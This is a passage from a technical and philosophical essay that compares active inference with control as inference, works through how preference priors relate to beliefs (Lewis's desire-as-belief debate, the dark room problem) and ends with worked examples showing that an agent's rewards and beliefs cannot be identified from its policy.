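where E averages over the states and observations predicted under π. If the agent's inferences are accurate, p(s|o) is the same as q(s|o,π), its belief about the state after it has followed the plan and seen o. The first two terms then form a KL divergence with a minus sign in front:

G(π) = −E[log C(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π))]

The agent favours plans with a low G. The first term is the expected surprise of the plan's observations under the preference prior, so it is low when the agent expects to see what it wants. The second term, a KL divergence, is the expected information gain, which measures how much the observation is likely to change the agent's belief about the hidden state.

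Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, also split the same quantity another way:

G(π) = KL(q(o|π)‖C(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

The first term, usually called risk, is the distance between predicted and preferred observations. The second term, ambiguity, is the entropy H that the observation would still have if the agent knew the state. The two versions agree because the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity.

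### A camera on the valve

Suppose an agent thinks a valve is as likely to leak as not, and can switch on an inspection camera or leave it off. The camera shows a drip if the valve leaks and a dry pipe if it doesn't. If the camera is off, the screen is blank. The agent's preference prior is 0.2 for a drip, 0.4 for a dry pipe and 0.4 for a blank screen.

With the camera off, the expected surprise is −log 0.4 = 0.92. With the camera on, it is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1.26, so the agent would leave the camera off if it considered only its preferences over observations. But turning the camera on would reveal whether the valve leaks, an information gain of log 2 = 0.69.

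| Option | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera off | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Clear camera on | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Blurred camera on | 1.26 | 0.19 | 1.07 |

The agent switches the clear camera on. The last row is for a blurred camera that shows the wrong picture 20% of the time. Its risk is still 0.57, but it adds an ambiguity of 0.50, so the agent leaves it off.

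An expected-utility maximiser with utility log C(o) would leave either camera off, because it values information only when it can use it in a later choice, and there is no later choice here. No other utility function over observations would reproduce the active inference agent's ranking either. The clear camera and the blurred one are equally likely to show a drip, so any such function would value them equally. The active inference agent ranks them differently because their expected free energies are 0.57 and 1.07, respectively.

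### Where each framework puts value

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write both frameworks in the same notation. Each framework starts from a model of states, actions and observations that contains no values, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The frameworks differ in where they add values to this model.

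Control as inference, or RL as inference, adds the optimality variable, which carries the reward, and leaves p(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state, as it was. The agent then minimises the sum of four terms:

- minus the expected reward
- the divergence between its beliefs about states and the dynamics, which is zero if the designer holds the dynamics fixed
- the divergence between its policy and the action prior
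- the ambiguity of its observations, which arises only when states are hidden

Active inference changes the probability of the observations themselves, without adding a variable. For example, it can make the preference prior proportional to exp(r(o)), where r(o) is the reward for observing o. The agent's objective then has the two terms derived above. If the agent infers a state-dependent policy instead of a fixed plan, the objective also includes the divergence from the action prior that appears in control as inference.

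Control as inference therefore encodes the reward as a likelihood, while active inference encodes it as a prior. Bayes' rule relates the two: p(o|s) = p(o)p(s|o)/p(s). The ratio p(s|o)/p(s) becomes an information gain when averaged inside a KL divergence, which is why active inference has a term for information gain and control as inference doesn't. A control-as-inference agent prefers states that produce clear observations, but it explores only by acting at random.

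To isolate the difference, Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood. If the log of this biased likelihood, log p̃(o|s), equals the reward, the variant's objective in a POMDP is exactly that of control as inference in a fully observed MDP. Because the part of the model that should describe observations now contains the reward, the agent has nowhere to record how states produce observations. With the blurred camera, for example, a control-as-inference agent can store both the 0.8 probability that a leak shows as a drip and a number for how bad a leak is, but the variant can store only one of them. Millidge and colleagues say that active inference therefore loses a degree of freedom, whereas control as inference keeps its model of the environment strictly separate from its goals.

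They link the contrast to a wider disagreement about minds. Control as inference suits the view that perception should give an accurate picture of the world, which a separate process then uses to plan. Active inference suits the view that perception serves action and may be usefully biased. They do not settle which way of encoding value is better.

The loss is clear in the variant, but less clear in the usual form of active inference. G averages over what the agent predicts will happen under each plan. If those predictions were biased too, the agent would expect good results from bad plans, so it still needs an accurate model to make them.

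### One distribution or two

The risk term, KL(q(o|π)‖C(o)), compares the agent's forecast of observations under a plan, q(o|π), with its preference prior, C(o). If these were the same distribution, the risk would be zero for every plan, and the agent would have no reason to seek one observation over another. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore needs a preference prior separate from its forecast.

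Working systems follow this two-distribution design. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write Q for the agent's predictions and C for its preferences. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, describe a single biased model that favours observations "both likely *and* beneficial", but the system they built treats reward as an extra observation with its own preference distribution, and its learned transition model contains no preferences. Such agents store preferences separately from beliefs, so an engineer could open the camera agent's table, see that a drip has a preference of 0.2, and change that number without changing the probability of a leak.

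A one-distribution design is a literal reading of the phrase "biased generative model". The agent stores a single distribution, which gives an outcome high probability if it is both likely and wanted, and takes each action with the probability that distribution assigns to it. We can build this distribution for the camera agent by multiplying each outcome's probability by the preference for it, then rescaling so the results sum to 1. A drip gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a dry pipe 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and a blank screen 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which rescale to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

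| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Preference for a drip | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Preference for a dry pipe | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Preference for a blank screen | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored probability of "camera on, drip" | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Stored probability of "camera on, dry pipe" | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Stored probability of "camera off, blank" | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The second agent doesn't mind drips any more than dry pipes, but thinks a leak is less likely than the first agent does. Both agents store the same distribution, so both switch on the camera 3/7 of the time. Because of this compensating change, even someone with access to the agent's memory can't tell from the stored 1/7 whether the agent dislikes drips or doubts that it will see one. In the two-distribution design, that person could read the answer from the tables.

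The phrase "biased generative model" can describe either design, so a claim about active inference agents in general may be true of only one of them.

### When active inference maximises reward

To compare the two approaches, Da Costa and colleagues derive the preference prior from a reward function by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where β sets how strong the preferences are. If the agent can see the state, its expected free energy is then, apart from a constant,

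G(π) = −βE[R] − H(q(s|π))

The agent maximises β times expected reward plus the entropy of its future states. As β grows, reward dominates, and entropy only decides between plans with equal expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues call this the zero-temperature limit and prove that the plan with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward.

Before the limit, β determines the agent's decision in the earlier choice between a safe reward of −1 and an even chance of 0 or −4. Apart from the constant, G is β for the safe action and 2β − 0.69 for the risky one, where 0.69 is the entropy (log 2) of the gamble's outcome. The agent therefore plays safe if β is above 0.69 and gambles if it is lower. Under exact conditioning on the optimality variable, by contrast, the agent gambled once the rewards were scaled up far enough.

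With moderate preferences, the agent tries to match a distribution rather than simply reach its best state. Suppose C gives one state a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. A plan that reaches them with those probabilities has zero risk, while a plan that is certain to reach the better state has a risk of 0.36. Sajid and colleagues point out that such an agent would divide its time between outcomes in proportion to their prior probabilities, whereas a reward maximiser would try to spend all its time in the most rewarding state.

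The standard scheme computes G for every fixed plan, sums exp(−G) over the plans that start with each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this is optimal in the zero-temperature limit when the agent plans one step ahead, but the guarantee does not cover longer horizons.

To see why, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or enter a corridor that leads at random to one of two rooms. In one room a reward of 1 is behind the left door, and in the other it is behind the right. The agent will see which room it is in, so entering the corridor is worth 1. But "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each work only half the time, so an agent that compares fixed plans values both at 0.5 and takes the 0.6.

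A later scheme called sophisticated inference fixes this. It scores an action by its immediate expected free energy plus that of the best actions available from whatever state follows. In the zero-temperature limit it coincides with backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present, so it is optimal over any finite horizon. The result extends to hidden states if the agent's inferences are exact. Da Costa and colleagues assume throughout that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and they note that sophisticated inference usually relies on approximations in practice.

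### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Most work on active inference contains little discussion of how to choose the preference prior. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four ways of choosing it in a three-by-three grid. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were, but had to learn what each action did. Each agent had 200 episodes of five steps and considered all 256 sequences of four moves, of which six reach the goal.

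A hard preference prior put almost all its probability on one tile, while a soft one spread it according to distance from the goal. Some agents had the same prior at every step. Others had goal shaping, in which each step had its own prior and the priors together marked out a route. There were ten agents of each kind.

| Preference prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
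| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without goal shaping | At the goal for 15% of the time |
| Hard, without goal shaping | At the goal for 14.2% of the time |

An agent needs four moves to reach the goal, so it can be there for at most one step in five, and the figures in the last two rows can't exceed 20%. Success rates in both unshaped groups fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. The gap between the two groups is small for samples of ten agents each. The unshaped agents did learn more about the grid and found all six routes, while the shaped agents mostly kept to one.

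The unshaped agents also gave some failing plans a better score than the successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. A flat distribution is closer to a sharply peaked distribution than one that peaks elsewhere is. The agent's predictions for a plan it has rarely tried are nearly flat, so the plan's risk is low.

The effect can be large. Suppose the preference prior gives the goal tile 0.92 and every other tile 0.01. A familiar successful plan crosses three other tiles, each with a risk of 4.61, before reaching the goal with a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent doesn't know where another plan leads and gives all nine tiles equal probability at each of the four steps, that plan's risk is 1.91 per step, or only 7.6 in total. Goal shaping removes the problem because it makes the tile the successful plan reaches at each step the preferred one.

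Two other parts of the design limited the damage in the experiment. The agents also scored plans by variational free energy, which penalised unfamiliar plans, and they chose each action by summing the probabilities of all the plans that specified it. Still, the risk term, which is supposed to measure how well a plan serves the agent's goals, improved because the agent was ignorant. Although the preferences were in a separate table, the score that used them depended heavily on how much the agent knew.

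### Learning what to prefer

Active inference agents can "learn preferences" in two different ways. In the first, the designer treats reward as an observation and gives the agent a fixed, strong preference for it. The agent then learns which states produce the reward by counting how often the two occur together. Da Costa and colleagues call this reward learning, but only the agent's beliefs change, as with the bandit player.

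In the second, the preference prior itself changes. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn what kinds of outcomes they can achieve and come to prefer them. Suppose an agent counts how often it observes each of two outcomes, a goal and a hole in the ice, with both counts starting at one. If it falls into the hole eight times and never reaches the goal, its preference for the hole rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

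Sajid and colleagues accept that an agent may settle into behaviour that looks like minimising reward in reinforcement learning terms. They regard this as a natural consequence of making reward a property of the agent rather than its environment. Their approach also gives up separation under evidence, because seeing an outcome more often makes the agent want it more.

### The case for a single objective

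The main practical argument for active inference is that its agents explore without a separate exploration bonus. Tschantz and colleagues tested this with a variant of expected free energy. In Mountain Car, where a car is rewarded only for reaching the top of a hill, their agent performed optimally after one trial. Two other versions, one without the information term and one that sought out uncertain transitions, did not explore well enough on average. In a simpler task, catching a ball in a cup, random actions were enough to find the reward, and all three agents did about equally well.

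Their agent also did much better than soft actor-critic, a standard model-free method, after 100 episodes of controlling a simulated running robot. This comparison is less informative about the objective, since only their agent had a learned world model.

Sajid and colleagues compared agents on a frozen lake of nine squares, one with a goal worth 100 points and another with a hole. With the goal in a fixed place, the active inference agent averaged 99.9 points and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent 99.8. When the goal and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes, the averages were 98.9 and 64.4 respectively. But the designers had built the two possible layouts into the active inference agent's model, so it could infer a swap from a single fall. The other agent had to unlearn the counts it had built up. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent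 with further design choices might do as well, so the result is stronger evidence for using a better world model than for writing preferences as priors.

The theoretical argument is that one principle, minimising free energy, covers perception, learning and action. However, the principle doesn't determine the formula for G. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge this and mention an alternative formula whose agents do not seek information. They keep the usual one because they want to model curious agents. To that extent, the designer still chooses to reward exploration, by defining the objective this way.

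The information term can also reward the agent for learning useless things. In the choice between the safe and risky actions, the risky action's extra log 2 is the information gained from seeing how a chance event turned out, which won't help the agent next time. Torresan and colleagues include other terms for learning about the transition probabilities, and those terms do shrink as a plan becomes familiar.

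Computation is another problem, because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With four possible moves, there are 256 plans of length four but more than a million of length ten. Da Costa and colleagues call scaling an outstanding issue and list several ways to search fewer plans. They also note that model-based reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty.

Even without an explicit exploration bonus, a designer must still decide how much information is worth, and does so by setting the strength of the preferences. If we double all the log preferences of the camera agent, its preference prior becomes 0.11 for a drip and 0.44 for each of the other observations. G is then 0.81 whether the clear camera is on or off, so the agent is indifferent. With any stronger preferences, it leaves the camera off. Without a separate weight on the information term, a designer who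 wants a less curious agent must therefore give it more extreme preferences.

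## Whether a preference can be a kind of belief

Storing a preference as a probability distribution doesn't make it a belief, because the same format can record either what someone wants or what they expect. The philosopher David Hume thought that no desire is a belief. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he called reason "the slave of the passions" and described a passion as an "original existence" that represents nothing. On this view, a desire cannot be false.

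In *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996), Lewis restates Hume in terms of decision theory. On this account, reason is the faculty that regulates belief, a passion is any desire, however calm, and people act to serve their values according to their degrees of belief. Hume also held that a perfectly rational agent's beliefs never require it to have a particular desire, as Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004).

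### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) also applies this distinction to unconscious states, such as patterns of activity in the senses, so it can apply to a machine too.

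*A State of Besire* (2021) attributes two common ways of making the idea precise to Michael Smith and Sergio Tenenbaum. In Smith's version, someone who sees that the room is cold tends to lose the belief that it is warm but keep the desire for it to be warm. Tenenbaum's version distinguishes the aim of reasoning about what is true from the aim of reasoning about what to do. The two versions can disagree about desires that fade. For example, people who have long gone without good health care may stop wanting it. They have lost a desire in the face of the facts, as beliefs tend to be lost in Smith's version, but they have not corrected a mistake.

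### An agent that expects 21 degrees

Suppose a heating agent "expects" its room to be at 21 degrees and turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than that. The expectation is a normal distribution with a mean of 21 and a variance of 1. The agent's thermometer has an error variance of 4, and it reads 15 ten times in a row.

Bayes' rule for bell curves takes an average of the prior mean and the readings, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and the ten readings together have 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. The new mean is

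(1 × 21 + 2.5 × 15) / 3.5 = 16.7

If the expectation is an ordinary prior, the agent now expects 16.7 degrees and no longer heats the room beyond that, so its preference has changed along with its belief. With a more accurate thermometer, whose error variance is 1, the same ten readings would lower the expectation to 15.5, and the agent would want a colder room. A person might also get used to a cold house, but the temperature they wanted would not depend on the accuracy of their thermometer.

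A designer can protect the preference by making the prior very precise. With a variance of 0.01, the expectation falls only to 20.9 and the agent keeps heating. But the agent is then very confident in a belief about the room's temperature that is wrong by nearly six degrees.

A thermostat needs only one such fixed number, because it compares its setting directly with each reading. This causes errors when readings are noisy. In a room at 20 degrees, the thermometer with variance 4 reads above 21 about 31% of the time, and each time the thermostat would wrongly turn the heating off. Averaging ten readings reduces this to about 6%. But the agent then has to keep an estimate that it updates with the evidence, as well as its fixed target.

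The expectation could instead be about the future. The agent can accept that the room is at 15 degrees now and still expect 21 in an hour, because it is about to turn on the heating. This forecast may be accurate. But if the agent then learns that the boiler is broken, it should lower its forecast to 15. If its desire for warmth were nothing more than that forecast, it would stop wanting to be warm just when it had most reason to look for an electric heater.

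### The dark room

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* describes how the brain can do this either by revising its model or by acting on the world to make its predictions come true. Some supporters conclude that the mind doesn't need separate desires. Yon and colleagues quote a 2020 article by Sander Van de Cruys, Karl Friston and Andy Clark, who wrote that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and so expects itself to press.

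Treating preferences as a kind of belief is attractive because one set of principles could then cover the mind and the rest of the living world. Yon and colleagues grant that any plausible biological system, "whether brain, bacterium or birch tree", behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings and acted to improve the model's fit.

The dark room problem is the standard objection. A dark, silent room is extremely predictable, so an agent that only wants to avoid prediction errors should go into one and stay there. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or go outside, where it will see one of ten equally likely sights. If it judges each option by an accurate forecast, the dark has a surprise of 0 and going outside has a surprise of log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the agent stays in the dark.

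The usual answer is that animals don't expect to be in dark rooms. If our agent has a fixed expectation of 0.01 for darkness and 0.099 for each of the ten sights, darkness has a surprise of 4.6 and each sight still has 2.3, so the agent goes out. But this only works while the expectation stays fixed. If the agent instead treats it as a belief based on 100 past observations, one of them of darkness, and updates it after 900 moments in the dark, the probability of darkness rises to 901/1,000 and its surprise falls to 0.10. Each outdoor sight now has a surprise of 4.6, so the agent stays in the dark.

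The information term in active inference also gives an agent a reason to leave the dark room, since there is nothing to learn there. But the term would not stop an animal that already knows its surroundings well from staying somewhere comfortable until it starved.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, considers the dark room to be evidence of an important dilemma for the approach. Yon and colleagues cite Klein's earlier work on what predictive coders want as a source for the objection that predictions can't motivate an agent unless implausibly many, or implausibly specific, predictions are wired into it. The heating agent needs only one such prediction, but an animal would need them for food, water, company and much else, and each would have to persist despite a lifetime of evidence against it. Supporters reply that the brain can adjust the weight it gives to predictions and to evidence,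 as the designer did by reducing the variance to 0.01.

### Whether the predictive brain has desires

Yon and colleagues object that this weighting is zero-sum. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence that could change it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Their example is reaching for a mug. In the predictive account, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes move the hand to make this true. Until the hand arrives, the brain has to give less weight to the signals that show where it really is. Yet people can watch their moving hand and correct its path when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

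Some people with drug addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. These cases count against treating desires as predictions of pleasure or success. They are weaker evidence against treating an urge as a prediction of one's own behaviour, since a person with an addiction may correctly expect to take the drug.

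Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain might not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as other levels do. They also suggest that predictive theories could restore the distinction by using models that predict states of the world and possible actions separately. But they think this would leave the unification incomplete, because animals that predict the future would differ in kind from viruses, which don't predict it.

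Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer have replied in defence of active inference that it keeps the everyday distinction between belief and desire. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, go further and say that active inference "explicitly preserves" the distinction. Friston, one of the paper's authors, had co-written six years earlier that there is no essential difference. In the POMDP models the paper discusses, the agent's beliefs are its posterior over hidden states and its model's parameters, and its desires are its prior preferences over observations. The agent can therefore represent that it is in one state while wanting an observation it hasn't yet had.

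The two statements are compatible if the first is about the mathematics and the second is about how the agent uses the numbers. Beliefs and preferences are both probability distributions, but in the two-distribution design that Wilson and colleagues describe, a low temperature reading changes only the beliefs, so the two have opposite directions of fit. The heating agent would store 15 degrees as its belief and 21 as its preference. This supports the claim that standard active inference agents have desires, but only because they don't treat the number called a prior as a prior. It doesn't solve the problem for a design in which a single expectation has to be both the belief and the goal, or show which design the brain uses.

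### Desire as a belief about what is good

Desire can also be reduced to belief in another way. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe appointing Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you have a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

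His opponent could say that the cold desire is simply the belief that hiring the best candidate is good. Lewis made this claim precise and tried to refute it with decision theory. Here A° stands for the proposition that A would be good. For simplicity, he treats things as either good or not good and measures desirability, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler of his two arguments has three premises.

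**Desire as belief.** For every proposition A, a rational agent's desire for A, written V(A), equals P(A°), its probability that A is good. The equality holds whatever the agent's beliefs are, including after they change.

**Bayesian updating.** When a rational agent learns E, its new probability for any proposition is its old probability for that proposition given E.

**Invariance.** Learning that A is true doesn't change how much the agent values A.

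Suppose the agent learns A. By the first two premises, its desire for A is now P(A°|A). By the third, this equals its earlier desire, P(A°). So P(A°|A) = P(A°), and A and A° are independent. Because the premises apply to every rational agent at all times, A and A° must stay independent whatever the agent learns.

Suppose A and A° are independent, each with probability 1/2, and the agent learns that at least one of them is true.

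| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that A is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that A is good, given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the first premise, the agent should now desire A to degree 2/3. If it then learns A, it should desire A to degree 1/2, but invariance forbids the change. Lewis concludes that a rational agent's desires can't always match its beliefs about goodness, because he thinks Bayesian updating is more secure than the claim that they do.

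The argument doesn't depend on the agent learning something as strange as "A is true, or A would be good, or both." If the agent instead learned that A and A° are not both true, the probability of A° would fall to 1/3, and its probability given A would fall to 0. Hájek and Pettit point out that making the match only approximate doesn't help either, since the gap can be large.

### Does learning A change its value?

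Invariance resembles separation under evidence in that what the agent learns should not change what it wants for its own sake. Lewis argued that invariance must hold for fully specific possibilities, because each already includes a hypothesis about what is good. He wrote that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, that would be good, no matter how sure he is that pain isn't good.

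Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reject the premise because it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. Jeffrey assigns a desirability of 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true. Suppose a warm room is worth 1 more than a cold one. The desirability of the room being warm is then 1 minus the probability that it is warm. This is 0.5 if the agent thinks warm and cold are equally likely, 0.1 if it is 90% sure the room is warm, and 0 once it is certain.

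This blocks Lewis's proof, but the agent doesn't care any less about warmth. The gap between a warm room and a cold one stays at 1, and only the zero point moves. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly say that changes in desirability needn't alter which possible worlds are better than others.

They also refute the simple version of the thesis with an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so under the thesis your desire to save her must be close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable, but that would require a probability close to 2, and probabilities can't exceed 1. If you are 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the thesis makes saving both only slightly more desirable than saving Ann alone.

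The example shows that a probability of being good is a poor measure of how good something is. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces it with expected goodness, which weights each possible degree of goodness by its probability. If saving one friend is certain to have goodness 1 and saving both is certain to have goodness 2, the desires now have strengths 1 and 2. Broome argues that this version is consistent with decision theory and that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept it. Under it, a rational agent's desires must match its expectations of goodness, but a follower of Hume can still say that the agent's desires determine what counts as good for it.

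### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both desire as belief and invariance by limiting what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world in two parts, its non-evaluative facts and its facts about what is good. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, and new evidence concerns only the non-evaluative facts.

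If A is an ordinary factual proposition and A°, the proposition that A would be good, concerns only values, learning A leaves the probability of A° at 1/2. The agent never receives the evidence in Lewis's example, "A is true or A would be good", because it mixes ordinary facts with facts about values. Desire as belief and invariance then both hold for such propositions.

The drawback is that no ordinary fact can teach the agent what is good. If a wise friend says that A would be good, hearing this can't change the agent's mind about A, because the friend's saying so is itself a fact. Bradley and List don't claim that facts and values can always be separated in this way. They say that where the two are correlated, we should expect someone's valuation of A to change on learning A, and invariance is no longer appealing. For example, an athlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump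 might prefer a world in which high jumping counts for more in athletic merit, then change this preference on learning that they will sprint well.

Although this construction labels desires as beliefs, it separates them from other beliefs as firmly as Hume did. The probabilities for values are in a separate part of the model, and observations of the world don't change them. An engineer could store them in their own file and treat them as a utility function.

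### What "good" refers to

Hájek and Pettit find a different gap in the argument. Lewis assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after the agent's beliefs change. But on some theories, what someone means by "good" depends on their state of mind. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", for example, it expresses a different proposition for each speaker, and perhaps for the same speaker at different times. In the table, the probability of the old proposition A° rises to 2/3, but "A is good" may now express a different proposition, whose probability still matches the agent's desire.

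Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy, because for almost any desire one can find some proposition with the same probability, and calling it "A is good" explains nothing. Hájek and Pettit answer that serious moral theories constrain which proposition can be chosen. On one form of consequentialism, the right action for an agent is the one with the highest expected goodness by that agent's own probabilities, so what is right for the agent changes when its probabilities do. Another worry is that two people who disagree about whether A is good would only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two people could still have something to discuss if they assume their minds work alike, because a difference in their attitudes would then indicate that one of them has made a mistake.

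They also mention that in Jeffrey's theory, an equation between V(A) and P(A°) can hold for one pair of P and V and fail for another pair that fits the agent's preferences equally well. This difficulty does not depend on learning.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts invariance but disputes the table. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. If desire is belief about goodness, H has desirability 1 and its negation has 0, since it would certainly be good for something good to happen. Jeffrey's averaging rule then makes the desirability of any proposition A equal to P(H|A), so P(A°) must equal P(H|A). Learning A can't change this probability, because it is already conditional on A. Campbell concludes that Lewis had no right to assume that A and A° could vary independently, as they do in the table.

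But this requires a proposition, A°, whose probability always equals a conditional probability, and Lewis argued in the 1970s that no general rule can construct such propositions. Campbell acknowledges this result but replies that it is controversial. Huw Price avoided the problem in 1989 by equating desire directly with the conditional probability P(A°|A), which is 1/2 in both columns of the table. Lewis replied that this amounts to measuring everything against one objective good, so that rational agents with the same priors and evidence would all have the same desires. Campbell thinks each agent could instead have its own H.

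The question is still disputed, but Lewis's theorem clearly refutes less than it first seems to. If invariance holds and the agent can learn anything at all, then there can't be, for every A, a fixed proposition saying that A is good whose probability always equals the agent's desire for A. The theorem doesn't rule out desires that follow expected goodness.

### A belief about goodness is not a prediction

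Lewis's opponents and the supporters of predictive processing both say that desires are beliefs, but they have different beliefs in mind. One is that a room at 21 degrees would be good, and the other is that the room will be at 21 degrees. They respond to different evidence:

| What the agent learns | "21 degrees would be good" | "The room will be at 21 degrees" |
|---|---|---|
| The room is at 15 degrees | No change | Less likely |
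| The boiler is broken | No change | Less likely |
| 21 degrees is bad for the people in the room | Less likely | No change, unless someone acts on it |

The heating agent's trouble with its thermometer therefore doesn't count against the view that desire is a belief about goodness. Someone can believe that a warm room would be good while knowing that theirs is cold, and this belief can lead them to act. Lewis's theorem doesn't apply to the view that desire is a prediction, because that view has no A°.

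Taken literally, though, the view that desire is prediction fails for a simpler reason. It would make the desirability of any proposition A, V(A), equal to its probability, P(A). By Jeffrey's averaging rule, P(A)V(A) + P(not A)V(not A) must equal the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, which would be 1 because its probability is 1. But if A has a probability of 1/2, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The equation holds only when A has a probability of 0 or 1, so an agent whose desires were its probabilities could not be uncertain about anything. Active inference avoids this problem by keeping the preference prior separate from the forecast.

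## Auditing an agent's beliefs and goals

Auditing an agent means finding out what it expects and what it pursues. An auditor can observe the agent's behavior, question it, or examine its internals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that fails to ask patients follow-up questions. The system may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and its behavior looks the same in either case. Harder training cases might correct overconfidence, but they would not correct a reluctance to burden patients.

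### Three agents with the same Q values

Savage's observer could offset a change in probability by rescaling utility. In an MDP, an observer can do the same by adding and subtracting. Suppose an agent has reward r and believes that the transition probabilities are P. Its Q values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_P[V(s′)]

where E_P averages over next states with the probabilities P, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) in state s. Now take any other transition probabilities P′ and define a new reward:

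r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E_P′[V(s′)]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for an agent with reward r′ and beliefs P′. The old Q values solve this equation, and when γ is below 1 it has only one solution, so they are also the new agent's Q values. Both agents therefore follow the same policy. Since P′ could be anything, an auditor who sees only the policy and knows nothing about the reward can attribute to the agent any beliefs about what its actions do.

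For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice, with no discounting, and ends in a good state worth 10 or a bad state worth 0. Agent A believes that action x reaches the good state with probability 0.8 and action y with probability 0.2. It assigns a reward of −3 to taking x and 0 to taking y. Agent B believes that either action reaches the good state with probability 0.5, and assigns a reward of 0 to taking x and −3 to taking y.

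| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that x reaches the good state | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability that y reaches the good state | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of the good state | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for x itself | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Reward for y itself | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Q(x) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q(y) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A takes x because x works better. B takes x because it can't stand y.

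Agent C has A's beliefs but doesn't care where it ends up. It enjoys x more than y. An auditor could therefore know exactly what C expects and still get its goals wrong. Reward shaping turns A's rewards into C's by adding γE_P[h(s′)] − h(s), where h can be any function of the state. This changes the Q values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. Here h is 10 in the good state and 0 elsewhere, so shaping subtracts 10 from the reward in the good state and instead rewards the actions before the agent reaches the next state, adding 8 for x and 2 for y.

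### What choices reveal

Two fields have worked on this problem for decades, largely separately. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics, estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, often to train a machine with it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both and find that they use much the same mathematics. In both, the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), as in RL as inference, but the fields explain the randomness differently. Economists attribute it to influences on the agent that the observer can't see, while inverse reinforcement learning builds in a preference for varied policies.

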